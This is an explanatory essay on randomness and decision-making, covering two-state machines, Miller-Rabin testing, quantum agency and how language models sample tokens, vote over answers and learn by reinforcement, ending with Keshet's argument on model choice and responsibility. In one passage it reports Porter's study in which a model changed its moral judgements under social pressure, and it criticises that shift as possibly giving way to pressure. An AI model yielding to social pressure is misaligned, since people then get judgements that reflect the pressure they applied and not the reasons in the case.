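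A random machine with the same two states can do better. It also switches to 0.9 after tails, but after each later heads it has about a 3% chance of switching back. The 0.99 coin produces tails so rarely that the machine usually has time to switch back before the next one, while the 0.9 coin produces tails often enough that the machine soon returns to the right guess. After the first few dozen tosses, it is right at least 77% of the time, however long the sequence. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover proved in the early 1970s that no two-state machine does better in the long run.

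A pseudorandom generator would work in this machine, but the generator's state takes up memory. Adding a 16-state generator gives the two-state machine 32 states, so the fair comparison is with the best deterministic 32-state machine, which could use the extra states to keep a rough count of tails.

Turing noticed in 1950 that random search saves memory. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can try 51, 52, 53 and so on, or it can pick numbers at random. Random picking doesn't require keeping track of what has been tried, but it may try the same number twice. The only solution is 81, which the systematic search reaches on its 31st attempt, while random picking takes 149 attempts on average. When solutions are more common, repeats matter less, and a systematic search may begin in a long stretch without any solutions.

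Pigeons seem to make a similar trade. Icard discusses experiments, published by Armando Machado in 1993, in which pigeons pecked a left or right key and received more food the more evenly they produced all sequences of a given length. They learned to alternate for single pecks, and to repeat left, left, right, right for sequences of two. For sequences of three, the shortest perfectly even pattern is eight pecks long, and none of the birds learned it. Almost all instead came to peck in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin-tossing. This fits Icard's view that randomness substitutes for memory, although the longer pattern may also have been too hard for the birds to discover.

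### Exploration

A learner does not start with the probabilities that the averaging proof assumes. Suppose a person eats at the same restaurant every week and always orders the dish with the best average so far. After one bad experience with the best dish on the menu, she may never order it again. She could avoid this by ordering at random now and then, and programs that learn by trial and error often do something similar.

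The fault in her original rule was that it never explored, not that it was deterministic. One well-known deterministic alternative, the upper confidence bound rule, gives every option a bonus for being unfamiliar. In a common version, after t meals in total, she orders the dish with the highest value of

average rating + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times she has ordered that dish and ratings run from 0 to 1. If one dish has averaged 0.7 over 50 meals and another 0.6 over 5, their values are about 1.10 and 1.87, so she orders the second. The bonus shrinks each time she orders a dish and slowly grows while she ignores it, so she never abandons any dish completely.

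A Bayesian with probabilities for how good each dish might be, and unlimited time to calculate, could work out an optimal deterministic plan for all her future meals. Icard notes that exact solutions to such problems generally require too much computation. A random rule may then be the best one available, and he thinks it is reasonable to use it, even if more thought would have produced a better deterministic one. Pseudorandom numbers are adequate for this, since the quality of the food doesn't depend on the generator's seed.

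Medical trials raise the same issue. Suppose an experimenter has four patients, two of whom have a trait that she knows could affect recovery, and gives two of them a treatment. If she chooses the two purely at random, there is a one in three chance that both patients with the trait end up in the same group, which would ruin the comparison. She should deliberately put one in each group. But other traits that she has not thought of may also affect recovery, and in a large trial random assignment tends to balance those as well. A pseudorandom generator does this equally well if its output is unrelated to the patients' traits.

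### Testing whether a number is prime

Computer scientists also use randomness for questions with one correct answer, such as whether a number is prime. Trying possible divisors takes far too long for a number with hundreds of digits. The randomized Miller-Rabin test is much faster but has a small chance of error.

To test an odd number n, the program divides n − 1 by 2 repeatedly until it reaches an odd number, d. It picks a base a at random from 1 to n − 1 and computes the remainder of a^d divided by n. It then squares that remainder repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time, to get the remainders of a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on up to a^((n−1)/2). The number passes the round if the first remainder is 1 or if any of them is n − 1.

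Every prime passes the test with every base, so a number that fails is certainly not prime. If n is prime, a^(n−1) always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. So as we repeatedly halve the exponent, starting from a^(n−1), we either reach a remainder of n − 1 or keep getting 1 all the way down to a^d.

For n = 25, the program halves 24 three times and gets d = 3. With base 2, the remainders are 8, 14 and 21, so 25 fails. With base 7, they are 18 and then 24, so 25 passes even though it isn't prime. Only four of the 24 possible bases (1, 7, 18 and 24) let 25 pass.

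An odd number that is not prime passes the test for at most a quarter of the bases. If the program runs k rounds and picks each base independently, the chance that such a number passes every round is at most 4^(−k), which for 10 rounds is less than one in a million. The chance that a number that has passed is not prime is slightly different, because it also depends on what share of the numbers tested were prime.

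If the numbers came from a known probability distribution, then by the averaging proof some fixed choice of bases would do at least as well as random ones. But with random bases, the error bound of 4^(−k) holds for each number, including one chosen to fool the test. A program that always uses base 2 classifies 2047 as prime, although it is 23 × 89, and running the program again gives the same result. With random bases, no number is reliably misclassified.

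Pseudorandom bases normally work well too. They would be unsafe if someone who knew the seed could choose the number, because that person could look for a composite that passes the test with those bases. For numbers below 2⁶⁴, mathematicians have shown that using the first twelve primes as bases never gives a wrong answer, so a deterministic version of the test is fast and certain in that range.

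Icard describes another case, in which a restaurant owner wants to know how many different customers came in during a year but cannot keep a list. Her program picks at random a function that turns each name into a number between 0 and 1, and stores only the smallest number so far. If the smallest is 0.002, it estimates that there were 500 customers. Repeat visits make no difference, because the same name always gives the same number. No deterministic method that uses so little memory comes close to the right answer for every sequence of customers. But after picking the function, this program is also deterministic. Any single function would give a bad estimate for some sequences, and picking one at random guards against this.

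### Whether randomness makes hard problems feasible

In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a deterministic test for primes that is efficient for numbers of every size, though slower in practice than Miller-Rabin. For decades before that, primality testing had been a leading example of a problem that seemed to need randomness. It is still unknown whether any yes-or-no problem needs it.

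Complexity theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient deterministic program can always answer correctly. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient program that can use random bits answers correctly with probability at least 0.99 on every input. Any fixed threshold above one half defines the same class, because the program can run many times and take a majority vote. Every problem in P is also in BPP, but nobody has proved that BPP contains anything more.

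Icard reported in 2019 that most researchers had come to believe that the two classes are equal. The main reason is a theory of pseudorandom numbers. Suppose a generator could turn a very short seed into a long string of bits that no efficient program could distinguish from random ones. A deterministic program could then run the randomized program with every seed and take the majority answer. A 20-bit seed, for example, has only about a million possible values. Theorists have shown that such generators exist if certain problems are as hard as they appear, but nobody has proved that they are.

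Even if P equals BPP, randomness may still make some programs considerably faster or easier to write, because "efficient" here covers any polynomial running time. Equality would also be consistent with the example of the two-state machine, because that machine has a fixed amount of memory however much evidence it sees, while a program in P can use more memory as its input grows.

### Reliable selection and quantum systems

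In most of these cases a program uses randomness within a process that is otherwise reliable. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, build reliability into their account of agency. They set three necessary conditions:

- The agent can build a model of the world, including its own place in it.
- It can use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions.
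- It can reliably select and perform the action with the highest expected utility.

For example, someone deciding whether to walk to work values exercise at 5 and getting wet at −10. If the chance of rain is 0.8, walking is worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and she should take the bus if that is worth more. Adlam and colleagues say their account is neutral about determinism. The agent may always take the best action, or choose with some randomness, for instance by taking better actions more often. But its modelling and selection can't be entirely random, because goal-directed behaviour needs some structure.

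They then ask whether a purely quantum system could meet these conditions. Such a system evolves according to the basic quantum law without collapse and without decoherence, the interactions with its surroundings that make large objects behave classically. They assume that its environment is usually also purely quantum, that the agent has fixed values and a limited set of actions, and that it knows for certain what each action would do to a given state. Their most important assumption is that an agent deliberates by copying its model of the world and trying a different action on each copy.

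Quantum theory makes such copying impossible in general. A quantum bit can be in state 0, state 1, or a combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Suppose a machine copies 0 as 00 and 1 as 11. Quantum evolution is linear, which means that its effect on a combination follows from its effects on the parts, so the machine turns a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. But two real copies would be

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩,

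which is the same only if a or b is 0. This is the no-cloning theorem, and it prevents a purely quantum system from copying an unknown state, either to build its model or to deliberate with it.

Even an environment that supplied unlimited identical copies would not solve the problem. The system could test one action on the first copy and another on the second, but would then have to apply the better one to a third. Because of linearity, a process that selects correctly when one action clearly succeeds and the other clearly fails will apply a mixture of both in intermediate cases. In one example, leaving the quantum bit alone would give a 75% chance of finding it in the desired state and flipping it would give 25%, but the circuit achieves only about 62.5%. Adlam and colleagues tested four circuits, which averaged roughly two-thirds, compared with one half for a state picked at random. They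 leave open whether better circuits exist.

Without collapse, a quantum system evolves deterministically, so it fails to select reliably because it cannot copy and compare information, not because of chance. If the system knows in advance that its environment will always be in one of a known set of fully distinguishable states, such as 0 or 1, it can copy them perfectly and meets all three conditions. Adlam and colleagues regard this as the classical case. The argument also would not apply to a system that deliberates without copying, though they doubt that a stored table of responses could cope with a complex environment.

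Adlam and colleagues think their result also creates difficulties for philosophers who rely on quantum chance to explain free will. Robert Kane, for example, holds that when a person is torn between two options, undetermined events in the brain help shape the effort of deciding. They ask how someone in a quantum combination of intending each option could stop to consider a third, since that would require a new copy of her model of the world. Kane does not propose it, but chance could instead enter after the options have been compared. It would then play much the same role as the pseudorandom number in the game-playing program, which was used only to choose between two moves the program had already rated equally good.

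## How language models sample, and what sampling does to accuracy

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A separate piece of software, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Deliberate randomness enters only when the decoder picks, so researchers can increase, reduce or remove it and see how the answers change.

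### From scores to a token

The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how the model scores each one. The network converts the text so far into a long list of numbers. Each token has its own list of the same length, which the network learned in training. To score a token, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, then adds up the products and a small constant. Scores can be positive or negative.

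The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the first token gets 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between the scores before the exponential, which favours the first token more strongly, and a temperature of 2 halves them.

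| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Some rows add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.) At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually uses greedy decoding instead, taking the token with the highest score.

To draw a token, the decoder gets a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudorandom generator. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 selects the first token, a number from 0.67 to 0.91 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third. A draw of 0.7 therefore selects the second token, but at temperature 0.5 it would select the first.

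In a real vocabulary, thousands of very unlikely tokens can add up to a noticeable probability, so many decoders discard some of them before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either way, the decoder rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With three tokens at temperature 1, top-k sampling with k = 2 raises the probabilities of the first two to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 does the same, because the first two add up to 0.91. At temperature 2 they add up to only 0.81, so top-p sampling keeps all three. Top-k sampling still keeps the same two, since temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens.

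### Which steps are deterministic

Running a trained network involves no deliberate randomness. Some training methods switch off parts of a network at random, but the software disables this when the model is in use. Softmax is ordinary arithmetic. Sampling a token is usually deterministic too, because the software uses pseudorandom numbers.

Two copies of a model with the same weights, text, decoder settings and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this assumes the same text always produces the same scores, which is harder to guarantee than it sounds.

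A sampling language model is stochastic if we leave the seed out of its state and deterministic if we include it. Hydari and Iqbal warn against imagining that the network explores several lines of reasoning at random. A standard network applies the same layers in the same order each time. When a "reasoning" model writes out its working before it answers, the differences between attempts may come entirely from the tokens the decoder drew.

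A single token can matter a great deal when a program acts on the output. In one example, a few tokens determine whether a customer-service program looks up an order or passes the case to a human. Whatever the program finds then becomes part of the text for the next step.

### The likeliest token and the likeliest answer

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, but this doesn't always produce the most likely complete answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer that starts with A has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that complete answer has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding chooses A first, so it can't produce the more likely answer that starts with B.

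A temperature between 0 and 1 can have a similar effect. At temperature 0.5, the probability of A rises to 0.69, so each of its two answers has a probability of 0.35. B's best answer was the most likely answer at temperature 1, but if B has only one other continuation, that answer now has a probability of 0.30, which is lower than that of either of A's answers.

A program could avoid this by comparing every complete answer, but there are far too many. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens.

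The most likely answer may also be wrong if the model has learned a common mistake. The averaging proof shows that some deterministic rule is right at least as often as a decoder that samples one answer. That rule could be sampling with a fixed seed that happens to give more correct answers, rather than greedy decoding, but nobody can identify such a seed without already knowing the answers.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different outputs

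Users who set the temperature to 0 often still get different answers to the same question. The variation begins with rounding. Computers store most fractions to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s together first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

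Each score in a language model depends on sums with thousands of terms, which a graphics chip divides among many processors. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) rejects the common explanation that the variation occurs because these processors finish in an unpredictable order. Running a language model normally involves no operation in which the finishing order affects the sum, and repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave identical results.

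Servers process requests in batches for speed. The number of requests in a batch changes, and servers divide up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would produce exactly the same outputs. But a user doesn't control what other people are asking. The user's question is only part of the server's input, so the output can vary even when the question stays the same. Similarly, the state of the solar system didn't include the starlight that kept Mary outdoors.

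Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the routines that add numbers with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new versions were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate test on a smaller model.

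Two wordings of a birthplace are equally correct, but the same effect can change test scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems, with a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. On MATH500, a much larger set of problems, the model's standard deviation was about 1 point even with the 16-bit format.

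Yuan and colleagues also recorded the model's probabilities at a point where two runs diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Near-ties like this are common in reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens and so have many chances to diverge. The different rounding leads the model to write different text, and whether that text reaches the right answer is largely a matter of luck. The rounding doesn't seem to make the model systematically better or worse. A single greedy run is therefore weak evidence of a model's accuracy, even though it involves no random draw. The researchers recommend either 32-bit arithmetic or many sampled runs with error bars.

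Engineers have since reduced the slowdown caused by making outputs repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a method for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. The method slowed SGLang by 34% on average, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs without the method and only one with it. *LLM-42* (2026) instead describes a server that generates text at full speed, periodically checks it against a replay with a fixed order of addition, and goes back if the two differ.

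These methods do not make different types of chip produce identical results. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, addressed that problem by fixing the order of every addition in the layers that do most of the computation. Those layers then gave bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia chip. The researchers also found variation unrelated to arithmetic. The standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into the prompt, so when a set of runs continued past midnight, the input changed and outputs diverged for up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have matched.

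### Temperature and accuracy

Recent experiments show that the effect of temperature on accuracy depends on the model, the task and how high the temperature goes. Earlier comparisons suggested that temperature hardly matters for questions with one correct answer. Renze and Guven reported in 2024 no effect on multiple-choice problems between temperatures of 0 and 1.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen openly available models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Each model answered 50 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 50 harder, ten-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, three times at each temperature. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 17 to 38 percentage points for six models and by at most 10 for the other seven.

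The six models more often rambled until they reached the length limit or stopped without giving an answer, but they did not choose wrong options more often. The share of runs without an answer rose by 26 to 78 points. Later training seems to matter, because Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points and Hermes-3, which has the same base model but different later training, lost 19.

La Rosa also tried top-k, top-p and other ways to discard unlikely tokens. At temperature 1.3, all of them helped the fragile models, and the best one usually recovered nearly all the accuracy those models had lost. In the models that had kept their accuracy, none did better than plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. Each test had only 50 questions, however, and he calculates that the results don't rule out a gain of up to 9 points. Still, these methods seem mainly to prevent a breakdown that many models don't suffer at ordinary settings.

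Some tasks are more sensitive to temperature. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested whether Microsoft's Phi-4 could convert nested expressions into text and back. Its accuracy was 35.7% at temperature 0, 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0. Accuracy fell most for expressions five levels deep, from 34.6% to 12.7%, while for those two levels deep it stayed between 53% and 63%. We would expect this pattern if a single bad token ruins the whole result. If each token had a 1% chance of being a fatal error, a 10-token result would avoid one 90% of the time and a 100-token result only 37%.

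On long reasoning tasks, however, greedy decoding can get stuck in loops. When a model repeats itself, the repetition becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token, and this can make further repetition the most likely continuation. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the model then keeps repeating itself. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that developers usually recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid such loops.

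*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of temperature on a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per weight. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 reduced the share of answers with loops from 28.8% to 18.0% and increased accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The accuracy of a smaller model, compressed in the same way, stayed at 16–17%, and almost all of its answers looped or ran out of space. Such heavy compression is unusual, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary models.

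Stronger models may be less sensitive to temperature. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), which asks models to write code that produces three-dimensional objects, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro each did about equally well at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0. All the Gemini models did worst at 2.0.

In these experiments, randomness has no general advantage when each answer is judged on its own. A moderate amount helps some models escape loops, though a deterministic rule against repetition might do the same. Too much randomness makes most models less accurate.

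### Voting over several answers

Sampling becomes more useful when a program can compare several answers. In self-consistency, the program asks a model the same question repeatedly at a temperature above 0 and returns the most common final answer. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and each attempt independently has a 0.6 chance of being right. A majority of five attempts is right if at least three of them are:

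10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68.

If each attempt has only a 0.4 chance of being right, the same formula gives 0.32, so voting lowers accuracy. It raises accuracy only when each attempt is more likely to be right than wrong.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If a model is right 30% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered over dozens of values, the right answer will usually get the most votes. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of independent attempts grows, the chance that the right answer gets more votes than a given wrong one approaches 1 if the model gives the right one more often, and 0 if it gives the wrong one more often.

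So voting looks for the answer that the model gives most often, by any route. Suppose that both continuations of A in the earlier example lead to the answer 12, and B's most likely continuation leads to 15. The most likely single sequence gives 15, but the model answers 12 in 60% of attempts, so 12 will win with enough votes. Voting uses random draws to estimate which answer has the highest total probability, because adding up every route to it would take far too long. It then picks the most common answer by a fixed rule, which is how it can beat a single greedy answer without contradicting the averaging proof.

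According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 attempts raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K.

### Shared errors

The calculation with five votes assumed that every question was equally hard. In practice, a model usually answers some questions correctly and consistently gets others wrong. Suppose its chance of being right is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. Its average is still 0.6. Five votes raise the first figure to 0.99 and lower the second to 0.16, for an average of 0.58, slightly worse than a single attempt. If the chances are 0.8 and 0.45 instead, five votes improve the average from 0.63 to 0.67, but unlimited votes would lower it to 0.5, because the majority answer would be wrong on every hard question.

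*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which the accuracy of majority voting rose and then fell as the number of attempts grew. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) discusses the same kind of result, in which accuracy improves on easy questions but gets worse on hard ones, and proposes that a program should first decide whether to vote on a question.

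*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of a mathematics competition for AI systems, expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. If N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, then

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. The formula implies a limit of 1/ρ, so even a million attempts would be equivalent to no more than 3.3. Giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, was meant to reduce the correlation but did not help. More attempts also left less time for each one. When one model made 32 attempts instead of 8 within the competition's time limit, its score fell from 31 to 26.

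Voting can raise a model's accuracy only as far as the share of questions on which its most common answer is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives an example in which a model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, but its most common answer was right on 45%, so more votes could raise its accuracy to 45% at most.

Models seem to make less varied mistakes when they reason at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, so the weights were the same in both conditions. Each model answered 1,171 problems, drawn from five tests, eight times at temperature 0.6. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, reasoning raised the chance that two of the larger model's wrong answers to the same problem agreed from 0.30 to 0.49. This chance rose in all ten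 comparisons. Reasoning still made the models more accurate, but it made the level of agreement between attempts a less reliable warning when they were wrong.

Across a wider group of eight models, voting still raised accuracy on the mathematics problems, by 1.1 percentage points for the models that reasoned and 3.5 for those that didn't. The reasoning models had less to gain because they started at about 95%, but voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both groups. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers in which a model seemed more confident, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test was reliably better than counting each vote equally.

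### Repeated attempts with a checker

A checker removes the need for the right answer to be popular. If a program can test each answer, as it can with code or a formal proof, the model has to succeed only once. Suppose that each attempt independently has a 0.1 chance of being right. With twenty attempts and a perfect checker, the chance of success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88.

Majority voting on such a question would do badly if most of the other attempts agreed on one wrong answer. With a perfect checker, more attempts can never reduce the chance of success.

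Repeated attempts help less when they share the same errors. If the model always solves one question in ten and never solves the rest, its average is also 0.1, but twenty attempts solve no more questions than one. The 88% figure holds only when the model has some chance on every question.

The chance of returning a right answer also depends heavily on the checker. Suppose the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, and the program stops at the first accepted answer. On each attempt, there is a 10% chance that the checker accepts a right answer and a 4.5% chance (90% × 5%) that it accepts a wrong one. Within twenty attempts, the program returns a right answer 66% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. Unlimited attempts would raise the chance of a right answer only to 69%, because about three in ten accepted answers are wrong.

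If greedy decoding is repeatable, it gains nothing from a checker that chooses among twenty attempts, because all twenty will be the same. Sampling with twenty different seeds provides the necessary variety, and so could a fixed list of twenty approaches to the problem. Ordinary decoders draw with pseudorandom numbers, so the benefits that researchers have measured from voting and repeated attempts do not depend on true randomness.

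### Why reinforcement learning needs varied attempts

Keshet writes that developers sample from a model only when it is in use, not during training. This is true of next-token training but not of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own sampled attempts.

In a common training method, the model makes several attempts at one problem and the training program compares their rewards. If two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. In a simplified version of the method, the program then makes the tokens of each successful attempt more likely in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and those of each failure less likely in proportion to 0.25. If all eight attempts were identical, as they would be with greedy decoding, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the problem. With a 10% chance of success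 on each attempt, eight varied attempts have a 57% chance of including at least one success to learn from.

The attempts have to differ from each other, but the training can still be repeatable. LMSYS made sampling above temperature 0 exactly repeatable by computing a noise value for each token from a seed, adding it to the token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. With the right kind of noise, this selects each token with the probability softmax assigns it. Two complete training runs with the same settings then produced identical results, even though the attempts within each run varied.

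Rounding errors, however, can disrupt this kind of training. The software that generates the attempts and the software that updates the model often add numbers in different orders, so they disagree slightly about how probable each token was. The model then learns from its attempts as if a slightly different model had made them. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, a model was improving at mathematics problems when its reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the company either corrected for the mismatch or made the two calculations identical to the last bit. The experiment was small, but it suggests that while a model needs to try different solutions to learn, it also needs an accurate record of how likely it was to try each one.

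Reinforcement learning also tends to reduce the variety it relies on, since it makes successful attempts more likely and other attempts less likely. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Saha and colleagues, which found that training on checkable answers narrowed the range of ways a model would continue its reasoning. A model that has become very consistent may do better on its first attempt but gain less from many additional attempts.

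## Choice, commitment and intention in language models

A language model may answer "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next only because the decoder drew a different token. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet denies that the model chose differently in such cases and argues that language models are not morally responsible for their outputs. He bases his conclusion about responsibility on claims about meaning, commitment and choice that would also apply to a model that only had to answer a question correctly.

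### Keshet's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Being an agent of this kind is what free will amounts to, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot regard their actions as their own.
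5. So language models are not morally responsible.

To support the first premise, Keshet compares someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver has committed himself to something that others can ask him to justify. The second premise is about what commitment requires. A person who intends to keep a promise understands what she has promised, can tell later whether she kept it, and can admit that a failure was hers.

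Intentionality here means being about something, so beliefs and fears have it as well as intentions. Keshet calls it intrinsic if a state has meaning for whoever is in that state, and derived if the meaning comes from other people. He gives the example of a thermometer, which can malfunction but can't be mistaken. Its reading has only derived intentionality, and he thinks the same is true of a language model's sentences.

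The third premise does not make free will depend on indeterminism. Keshet holds that a person acts freely when she weighs competing reasons, acts on what she judges best, and can regard the action as her own. Elsewhere he defines free will as a capacity to determine one's actions in a way that external causes alone do not explain. This sounds closer to incompatibilism, but he tells compatibilists that his account is consistent with theirs. In his view, randomness adds indeterminacy but does not make anyone the author of the result, so he would not credit a model with choice just because engineers replaced its pseudorandom generator with a radioactive source.

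Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Keshet draws on John Searle, who argued that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could acquire meaning. He adds that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. He extends the argument to reasoning models. They may compare several solutions, but he says they usually select one by its likelihood, its agreement with the others or an external score, and not by recognising a reason as a reason.

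This argument has a gap, because Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. If it does, a scientist could in principle describe a person's brain entirely in terms of inputs, outputs and probabilities, and the person's thoughts would still mean something to her. So the fact that a language model can be described this way doesn't show that its states mean nothing to it. Keshet needs some further difference between models and brains, and he looks for it partly in how models learn.

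### Training on checked answers

Keshet claims that developers do not use sampling in training, that a model learns without generating text on its own, and that the training objective encodes regularities in language use rather than truth conditions. These claims fit next-token prediction but not the later stage of reinforcement learning on checked answers.

He could reply that the thermometer is still a good comparison. A factory can adjust each thermometer until its readings match those of an accurate one. The readings then track the temperature very closely, but nobody would conclude that they now mean something to the thermometer. Similarly, the standard that a checker applies belongs to the engineers who wrote it.

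This reply protects his conclusion but makes his facts about training irrelevant, because if no kind of training could give a model intrinsic intentionality, it doesn't matter that next-token training doesn't. The argument then rests on Searle's claim about symbols, which philosophers have disputed since 1980. Someone who accepts a theory like Millikan's, in which a history of selection gives brain states their content, will also ask why a history of rewards couldn't do the same for a model.

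The requirement that an agent regard its actions as its own is harder for a language model to meet. Rewarding a model for the right answer does not give it any stake in standing by that answer later. This failure may be partly due to a lack of memory, however. A model can compare its two statements about promises when both are in the same conversation, because it receives both as text. It can't compare them across separate conversations unless other software stores what it wrote.

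Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, agrees with Keshet that free will doesn't require indeterminism but reaches the opposite conclusion. Porter set a language model's temperature to 0 to exclude chance, gave the model moral dilemmas, and then introduced personal relationships and social pressure. The model adjusted its judgements. Porter takes this as evidence that it responds to reasons and so has free will in Dennett's sense.

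This evidence is ambiguous. If a model recommends saving five strangers, then changes its answer when told that its friends would disapprove, it has responded to something, but giving way to pressure is often a failure to respond to reasons. A better test would compare the effects of relevant and irrelevant information. Porter also expects models to experience discomfort when they notice an inconsistency, but a model's text alone cannot establish that they do.

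### Chance first, reasons afterwards

Keshet treats sampling as the final selection of an output. Some philosophers have given chance an earlier and more useful role in decisions. William James suggested in 1880 that new ideas are like the variations in Darwin's theory, since the brain produces them partly by accident, and experience then confirms or refutes them. In his 1884 lecture "The Dilemma of Determinism", he told his audience that it was still open whether he would walk home by Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street.

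Daniel Dennett worked out a version of this idea in his 1978 essay "On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want". Libertarians here are people who believe in a kind of free will that requires indeterminism. Although a compatibilist, Dennett thought he could offer them a sensible account of where the indeterminism might be. In the first stage of his model, a partly undetermined process brings considerations to mind. In the second, the agent discards the irrelevant ones and reasons from the rest to a decision. The second stage can be entirely deterministic.

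For example, a programmer is deciding whether to release a new version of her software on a Friday. It occurs to her that customers are waiting, that the weather is nice, and that nobody will be on call over the weekend. She ignores the weather, decides having nobody on call matters more than the customers' impatience, and waits until Monday. Even if chance affected which thoughts came to her, her reasons explain her decision.

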